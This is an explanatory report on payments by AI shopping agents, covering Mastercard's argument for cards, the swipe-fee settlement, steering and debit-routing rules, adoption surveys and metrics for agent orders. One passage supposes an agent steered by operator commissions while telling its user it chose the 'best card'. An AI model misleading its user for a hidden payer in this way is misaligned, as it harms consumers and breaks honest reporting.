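*Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Miebach attributes his confidence in cards to Mastercard's scale, access to data and management of risk. Visa, American Express and Capital One also claimed agents' purchases as their market that week, according to the same article. Mastercard's three advantages are mostly reasons it expects to beat its rivals. The benefits a consumer would notice are acceptance, credit, rewards and protection against fraud.

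The best of these arguments today is that cards are widely accepted. An agent that searches widely for a racket may find the best price at a shop its owner has never heard of, and a card will probably work there, while a stablecoin will work only if the shop has arranged to take it. This advantage could shrink quickly among some shops, because a company like Shopify or Stripe can switch on a new payment method for many shops at once. It should last longest among shops abroad and small shops on custom-built sites.

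Credit matters more as the price goes up. Someone who can't pay $2,000 for a refrigerator today needs a loan, which a credit card provides but a bank transfer or stablecoin doesn't. Many online checkouts already offer installment plans from other lenders, and an agent could compare their terms with the card's.

Rewards are a good reason for an individual to use a rewards card, unless the shop offers a larger discount for paying another way. Using them to argue that cards are the better system is close to circular, because merchants fund the rewards through their fees and recover at least some of that money in their prices.

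The card's protection is worth a lot when the shop is unfamiliar or the agent picked the product. It is worth little on a routine reorder of coffee from the same roaster, where a cheaper payment method would do. Because the right method varies from order to order, no fixed rule, such as "always use my card" or "always pay the cheapest way", suits every purchase.

### Who profits from the agent's choice

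Mastercard earns more when people spend more on its cards, so it has a financial interest in its advice. The advice can still be right, but Mastercard will probably discuss the rewards a consumer would lose and not the discounts she might gain.

The banks that issue the cards have even more to lose than Mastercard. On the $280 order, a switch from credit to regulated debit cuts the issuer's income from perhaps $6 to 36 cents, while Mastercard may still handle the payment. CitriniResearch likewise puts card-focused banks in greater danger than the networks. Mastercard depends on those banks to issue its cards, so it has reason to defend their income as well as its own. Credit is doing well so far, with US credit volume on Mastercard's cards growing 10% in the third quarter of 2026, against 1% for debit, according to PYMNTS.

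Merchants have the opposite interest, which also differs from the consumer's. A shop that saves $4.87 when an agent pays by bank transfer may keep all of it. If the agent switches without getting a discount, the buyer loses $4.20 while the shop's margin improves.

The agent's operator is the hardest party to judge because its interest is the least visible. *How Mastercard plans to compete in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that banks, financial technology companies and card networks are all competing for a share of the revenue from agents. An operator could earn a commission from a bank for making its card the default, or from a wallet company for sending it payments. It could also earn money by steering users to a stablecoin. A stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the dollars that back the coin and can share this with whoever brings in users, as Circle, which issues USDC, does with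 the crypto exchange Coinbase.

A bank could pay an agent's operator to make the bank's card the default. Nobody has shown that such payments influence how today's shopping agents choose a payment method, but a consumer would have trouble noticing if they did. When an agent writes "I used the best card for this purchase," "best" may mean best for the consumer or best for the operator. The disclosure rule in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers payments from merchants, so it might not cover these payments from banks.

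Consumers can partly protect themselves by giving the agent specific instructions. The tennis player could tell her agent to use her usual credit card, to suggest another of her cards if it earns her at least $5 more, and never to pay from her bank account at a new shop without asking. An operator that wants her trust should log the options the agent compared and disclose any payment it received. A bank or merchant reviewing an agent should ask for that log, because a sample of 50 purchases would show whether the agent favors one payment method when another is better for the customer.

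### What US merchants may do to steer payments

Steering means encouraging customers to pay one way rather than another. US merchants can already do this in several ways, though the rules differ for credit and debit cards.

Discounts are the simplest case. Under federal law, card networks can't stop a merchant from offering a discount for paying by cash, check or debit card. A shop can therefore take $5 off an order that an agent pays for with a debit card.

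**Surcharges** on credit cards are legal in most states, but some, including Connecticut and Massachusetts, ban them. Network rules also limit a surcharge to what the merchant pays to accept the card, and prohibit surcharges on debit cards. If a shop added 2.5% to the $280 order, the $7 surcharge would exceed the $4.20 reward by $2.80. An agent told to keep to the chosen card would pay it. It would be better for the agent to check whether the shop takes her debit card without the surcharge, and ask her which card to use.

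US law lets the merchant, rather than the consumer or the agent, choose which network carries a debit card payment (**debit routing**), and requires a debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks. Since July 2023, the Federal Reserve's rules have made clear that this applies to online purchases. So even if a consumer chooses a debit card with the Mastercard logo, the merchant can send the payment over a cheaper network. No such rule applies to credit cards, although the Credit Card Competition Act, a bill that merchants' groups support, would create one.

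Tokens complicate routing because a rival debit network can't process the payment unless Mastercard tells it which account the token stands for. In December 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Mastercard of refusing to share this information for online purchases with debit cards in phone wallets, forcing merchants to use Mastercard's network. Mastercard agreed to an order that requires it to provide the account details.

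It's unclear how a rival network would process an agentic token entered in a checkout form. It would need the real card number and probably a way to have Mastercard check the one-time code. Without these, merchants lose the choice of network that the law gives them, and tokenized debit becomes more expensive than the debit they accept now. Merchants that route debit payments to save money should test this before they encourage agents to pay with debit tokens.

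The debit cap may also change. A federal judge in North Dakota ruled in August 2025 that the Federal Reserve had set it unlawfully, but left the cap in place during an appeal. Anyone repeating the $280 calculation will need the current figure.

### The unfinished settlement with merchants

The settlement of a 2005 lawsuit could give merchants more ways to steer customers to other cards. Merchants accused Visa and Mastercard of charging too much to process credit card payments, and a judge gave preliminary approval to a revised settlement in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). The settlement isn't in force, because Judge Brian Cogan ended a November 16 hearing without deciding on the networks' request for final approval, as Radar Digital reports.

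Visa (2026) and Radar Digital list the main terms. Applied to the tennis order, they would work out like this:

| Proposed term | What it means for a $280 credit card order |
|---|---|
| The average interchange rate falls by 0.1 percentage point for five years | The shop saves about 28 cents |
| Posted rates on standard consumer cards can't exceed 1.25% | Interchange on such a card is at most $3.50 |
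| Shops can refuse premium or commercial cards and still take standard ones | The agent may need a second card |
| Shops get more freedom to surcharge, even if they don't surcharge other credit networks | The agent may find a higher total at the last step |
| Online shops can choose which digital wallets to offer, under some conditions | Unclear, since an agent's token may or may not count as a wallet |

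The rate cut is small, about 4% of the average fee. The right to refuse premium cards could matter much more. Payments Dive reports that Cogan called it arguably the central relief in the deal, because networks have until now required a merchant that takes any of their credit cards to take them all. Few shops would risk losing a sale by turning away a person with a premium card. The risk is smaller with an agent, because it can submit another card within a second if its owner has enrolled one.

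In practice, Mastercard's advice would prevent some purchases. If a consumer has enrolled only her premium travel card, an agent that keeps strictly to it can't buy from a shop that refuses such cards. Operators should let users enroll a backup card and say when the agent may use it. They should also have the agent check for surcharges before it submits a token, since a surcharge can push the order total above the token's limit.

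Published estimates of the settlement's value differ widely. Radar Digital gives $38 billion in savings through 2031, calculated by two economists the plaintiffs hired, and notes that this is a forecast of lower fees, not a payment to merchants. Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Amped-Up Swipe-Fee Deal Wins Judge's Nod* (2026) puts it at more than $200 billion. The larger figure probably covers a longer period or counts the extra competition that the new rules might bring. The value of that competition is guesswork until merchants show how many cards they will refuse.

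Many merchants oppose the deal, and the court received more than a thousand objections. PYMNTS reports that Walmart told the court the settlement "offers no meaningful relief" to large national chains, partly because merchants would still have to accept cards from every issuing bank. Walmart wants to be able to refuse one bank's cards and accept another's, which would let it bargain with banks over fees. It also objects to giving up antitrust claims for eight years.

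Lloyd Constantine, a lawyer whose firm represented merchants in another part of the case, told Payments Dive that he expects final approval. Doug Kantor of the National Association of Convenience Stores has promised to appeal if the deal is approved, and *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reports that analysts also predicted an appeal. If Cogan rejects the deal, the case could go to trial in 2027. Either way, these terms are still too unsettled for merchants to build their plans for agents around them.

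### Mastercard's own alternatives to cards

According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, its service for payments between businesses' software, on June 10, 2026, and the service can guarantee settlement in stablecoins as well as by card. In the company's example, a merchant's agent sets up an online store by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different sellers.

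Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, expects such payments to be very small, very fast and very numerous. Ordinary card pricing suits them badly. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 pieces of data at 2 cents each, for a total of $20. If each purchase carried a fixed card charge of 10 cents, the charges would come to $100. The agent could combine the purchases into one payment if they all came from the same seller, but not if they came from several hundred. The consumer also has no miles to earn and nothing to return, so most of the reasons for using a favorite card disappear.

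Two deals suggest the same thing. Mastercard completed its purchase of BVNK, a company that handles stablecoin payments for businesses, on August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Mastercard Posts $5.31 Adjusted EPS; Shares Gain 2.8% Premarket*. On September 17, Alchemy, which provides blockchain infrastructure for apps and AI agents, announced in a social media post that it was partnering with Mastercard on a way for agents to pay. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard was to introduce it that week. It's unclear whether the agents pay with cards, stablecoins or either.

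In October Mastercard followed up with a demonstration of its machine service, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). A demonstration doesn't show that businesses use the service regularly.

These investments are compatible with the advice to keep to the chosen card, since that advice concerns people's shopping and the machine service is mainly for businesses. They also protect Mastercard if the advice turns out to be wrong. A company that earns a fee for checking permissions and guaranteeing settlement can do reasonably well whether the money moves by card or by stablecoin, but banks that depend on interchange fees don't have this protection.

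If Mastercard's machine service can attach permissions and spending controls to a stablecoin payment, an agent doesn't need a card to operate within limits, which weakens one part of Mastercard's argument. The case for the consumer's chosen card would then depend on what the issuer adds: rewards, weeks of interest-free credit and the right to get the money back.

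## Measuring how far it has got

How urgently merchants and banks need to prepare depends on how many purchases agents complete and pay for. Most published numbers count something else, such as the cards that agents could use, the AI companies that work with a network, or the shopping visits that begin with an AI assistant. Announcements tend to mix these figures with the number of purchases agents pay for.

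### Cards, partners, visits and purchases

The closest figure for enabled cards is Mastercard's 99% from spring 2026, which is a share of issuers rather than of cards. A count of the people who have enrolled a card with an agent would be more useful, but neither Mastercard nor Visa seems to have published one. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) gives a total for all Visa credentials, whether or not an agent can use them.

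Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production on October 27, 2026, and expected to double that number in the coming months. This is a stricter measure than counting signed partners, because each partner's service has to be live, but it doesn't measure how many purchases each one handles. Mastercard doesn't seem to have given a comparable total for Agent Pay.

A partnership can also be announced months before anyone can use it. Visa announced in June that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT (Sunil, 2026, *Visa partners with ChatGPT, enabling the chatbot to independently shop for you*). ChatGPT Wallet opened five months later, at first only to US subscribers on the Pro plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

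No public source seems to give a reliable share of shopping visits that begin with an AI assistant, though growth rates are easier to find. The market research report *Global AI Shopping Agents and Agentic Commerce 2026*, from yStats.com, puts the growth of AI-driven traffic to US retailers at up to 4,700% in the year to July 2025. That is up to 48 times the earlier traffic, but a shop that used to get one visit in 5,000 from an assistant would still get only about one in 100.

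The nearest substitute is a survey, PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), in which 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. The figure is a share of shoppers, not of visits, and it includes the 22% who used a merchant's own assistant, many of whom were presumably already on the merchant's site. Only 23% of merchants in the same study could clearly identify AI traffic and purchases, so merchants' own counts are probably too low.

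Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (May 2026) gives the most cited estimate of purchases made through agents, which is that agents mediate about 0.4% of global online purchases by number and 0.2% by value. If both figures are right, the average agent-mediated order is worth half as much as the average online order. Mastercard took the figures from a benchmark by Presenc AI, a vendor. "Mediated" may include purchases that a person paid for, in which case the share paid for by agents is smaller.

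Vaughn's *89% of Merchants Prepare for Agentic Commerce. Only 3% See Agent Transactions* attributes a much higher figure, 3%, to the payment company Checkout.com. In the article's text, this is the share of transactions that involve agents, but the headline could also mean that 3% of merchants have seen an agent transaction. These claims are very different, so the figure is hard to use.

The card networks could show how many payments agents make, but they haven't. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told analysts that agentic commerce would remain "very small" relative to Visa's whole business over the following four quarters. This forecast is more credible than most because he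 has strong reason to promote agentic commerce. In September, he had similarly said that consumers were shopping with AI but not yet giving agents control of payment (*Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*, PYMNTS, 2026).

### Would people let an agent pay?

Most of the companies behind the surveys on this question sell something related to payments by AI agents. Visa commissioned the PYMNTS Intelligence study, although PYMNTS kept editorial control. ACI Worldwide, a payments software company, commissioned the survey of fashion shoppers described in Sataua's Fortune article, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Mastercard's report relies on a survey by the consulting firm Accenture. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, has less at stake in payments.

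PYMNTS is also close to Mastercard, whose October position is known from a PYMNTS article. The two convened a roundtable on agentic commerce in September, which PYMNTS (2026) covered as news, and PYMNTS regularly interviews Mastercard executives. These ties are a reason to be cautious about PYMNTS's enthusiasm, but less so about its survey results, several of which are awkward for the sponsor.

| Survey | Who answered | What they would allow | Result |
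|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence, for Visa | 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, early 2026 | Full autonomy for the agent | 6% |
| The same | The same | Access to saved payment credentials | 35% |
| The same | The same | Purchases by an agent, given the right safeguards and benefits | 61% |
| ACI Worldwide | US and UK consumers who buy fashion | Purchases without approval, under preset conditions | 7% |
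| Accenture, cited by Mastercard | 26,000 people in 16 countries | Independent purchases within guardrails they set | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Purchase decisions by AI, in low-stakes categories such as household supplies | At most 11% |

The four low results are closer than they may look, because in a random sample of 322 people, chance alone can move a result of 11% by more than 3 points in either direction. Roughly 5% to 11% of people would let an agent buy without asking.

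Measured support depends far more on the wording of the question than on the sample. In the Visa-commissioned study, it ranges from 6% to 61% depending on what people pictured. The 61% seems to combine everyone who accepted at least one of eleven conditions, such as a price drop or free returns, and no more than 22% accepted any single condition. PYMNTS (2025) reported that 45% would be "comfortable" letting agents complete purchases, in an article that featured the processor Worldpay. Worldpay finds that 30% to 34% would trust agents with retail purchases of up to $50, but only 21% to 24% with purchases of $101 to $500. A merchant planning for unattended purchases should use the low figures.

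For a $300 purchase, 52% of consumers wanted no AI involvement in choosing the payment method, another 25% would accept a recommendation they could approve, and only 8% would let the agent automatically pick whatever costs least. This supports Mastercard's view that people want their own choice respected, and weakens the idea that they will soon tell agents to find the cheapest way to pay. But 58% of merchants think agents will choose payment methods based on rewards, fees and costs.

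### Why willingness and use differ

The 9% and 0.4% figures differ partly because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of orders. If 9% of shoppers would let an agent buy alone, and each gave it one in twenty of their online orders, agents would place 0.45% of online orders. The one in twenty is made up, but the example shows that both figures can be right.

Answering a survey also takes less effort than using an agent. In a second Gartner survey, of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them, TechIntelPro reports. An agent saves little time if its user has to repeat the work. The doubts are reasonable, because AI models failed 42.8% of the test runs in a shopping benchmark that Visa (2026) released in November.

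Many people who were willing also had nothing suitable to use. Sataua reports that on September 17, 2026, Mastercard introduced an option that lets an agent pay with a virtual card without checking with the user before each purchase. People who answered surveys in the spring were mostly judging something they had never tried.

People could eventually use agents more than they now say they would. Mastercard points out that typing a card number into a website once felt reckless too, and its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to give agents more authority after repeated successful purchases (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026)). This is plausible for household supplies. But Mastercard's own report also warns that early mistakes could lead people to restrict agents to small tasks.

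### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched on September 29, 2025, provides the best public evidence of what shoppers do, as opposed to what they say. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) called the launch a direct challenge to Google.

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's checkout from that November. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was roughly a third of the rate among people who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart ended the pilot in March 2026. According to Mastercard, merchants had complained about low conversion, and OpenAI scaled the feature back that month.

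Walmart remains in ChatGPT but has moved checkout back to its own system. Its assistant, Sparky, now runs inside ChatGPT, where shoppers sign in to their Walmart accounts and keep their usual carts. OpenAI has since refocused its business tools on helping users discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative*, published on November 11.

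But two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, in which users link their own cards and keep their cards' rewards and protections (International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)). Mastercard had called for something very similar two weeks earlier. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on how many purchases people make with the wallet.

Instant Checkout shows that a huge audience and a working payment method aren't enough to make people buy. It is weaker evidence about agents that pay on their own, because a person still chose to make each purchase. Walmart's comparison is also imperfect, because someone who clicks through to a shop is probably closer to buying than someone who is still chatting. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if the two checkouts were equally good.

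Mastercard concludes that "distribution without infrastructure is not enough", but it sells that infrastructure and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Shoppers may instead have missed their usual accounts and carts, which Walmart restored.

### What a merchant or processor should measure

In the Visa-commissioned study, 67% of merchants thought agents would bring in at least 5% of their digital sales within two years. To get from 0.4% to 5% in that time, agents' share would have to grow about 3.5-fold each year. A merchant can tell whether its share is growing that fast only by tagging agents' orders and comparing them with its other online orders.

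| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved orders ÷ orders sent for approval | Count orders, not attempts, because agents may retry |
| Wrongful declines | Genuine orders declined ÷ genuine orders sent for approval | Has to be estimated, by asking a sample of declined customers |
| Fraud rate | Approved orders that prove fraudulent ÷ approved orders | Keep these apart from complaints about the wrong item |
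| Chargeback rate | Approved orders that lead to a chargeback ÷ approved orders | Group by the month of the order, and wait several months |
| Abandoned checkouts | Checkouts with no attempt to pay ÷ checkouts started | Leaves out agents that the site blocked earlier |

In the study, 54% of merchants said they would judge the return on agentic commerce by customer satisfaction, 41% by lower fraud and payment losses, and 30% by fewer abandoned checkouts. The measures listed didn't include approval rates or wrongful declines, though an agent's order can easily fail at the approval stage.

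The comparison has to be between orders in the same price range and product category. Otherwise, if agents' orders are worth half as much as others on average, an issuer may approve more of them just because they are small. Untagged agents also blur the comparison, because a shop that recognizes only registered agents counts all the rest in the "other" group.

### An invented example with 10,000 agent orders

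Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders from agents and 10,000 comparable orders from people. Every figure here is made up. Each order is for $100, of which the shop keeps $20 after its costs. A chargeback costs it $125: the lost $20, the $80 it spent on the order and a $25 fee. To keep things simple, the shop loses every dispute and never gets the goods back.

| | Agent orders | Other online orders |
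|---|---|---|
| Sent for approval | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 9,400 (94%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Profit before chargebacks | $188,000 | $180,000 |
| Chargebacks | 141 (1.5% of approved) | 45 (0.5% of approved) |
| Cost of chargebacks | $17,625 | $5,625 |
| Profit | $170,375 | $174,375 |

The agents' higher approval rate brings in an extra $8,000, but their 96 additional chargebacks cost $12,000, so the shop ends up $4,000 worse off. A processor that reported only the approval rate would mislead the shop.

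The profit on each order sent for approval is

$$\pi = A\,(m - dL)$$

where *A* is the approval rate, *m* the profit on an undisputed order, *d* the chargeback rate and *L* the cost of a chargeback. With these figures, agent orders do worse than the others once their chargeback rate passes about 1.16%.

The shop may still be better off accepting agents' orders. It earns about $17 on each one, only 40 cents less than on a person's order, so it comes out ahead if just 230 of the 10,000 agent orders are sales it would otherwise have missed. PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* rightly stresses that merchants need to learn whether agents bring new revenue or only change how existing customers buy. None of the five measures shows this, but a shop could get some idea by checking how many agent orders come from new customers.

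Few shops will have this much data. If agents place 0.4% of orders, a shop needs 2.5 million online orders to collect 10,000 from agents. A shop with 50,000 orders a year would get about 200 from agents, of which 188 would be approved at the same approval rate. If the true chargeback rate were 1.5%, the shop should expect about three chargebacks, but it would have a 23% chance of seeing one or none, which could make agents look as safe as people. If the true rate were only 0.5%, it would have a 7% chance of seeing three or more, which would make agents look at least three times as risky as they are.

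Even 10,000 orders in each group would barely be enough to settle the question, because the $4,000 difference is only about twice what chance would typically produce. A small shop should treat its first few chargebacks as cases to investigate, and ask its processor for chargeback rates pooled across many merchants, along with the number of orders used to calculate them. The processor should break those rates down by type of goods. If agents mostly buy concert tickets and people often dispute ticket purchases, agents will look risky overall even when their ticket orders are disputed no more often than other buyers' ticket orders.
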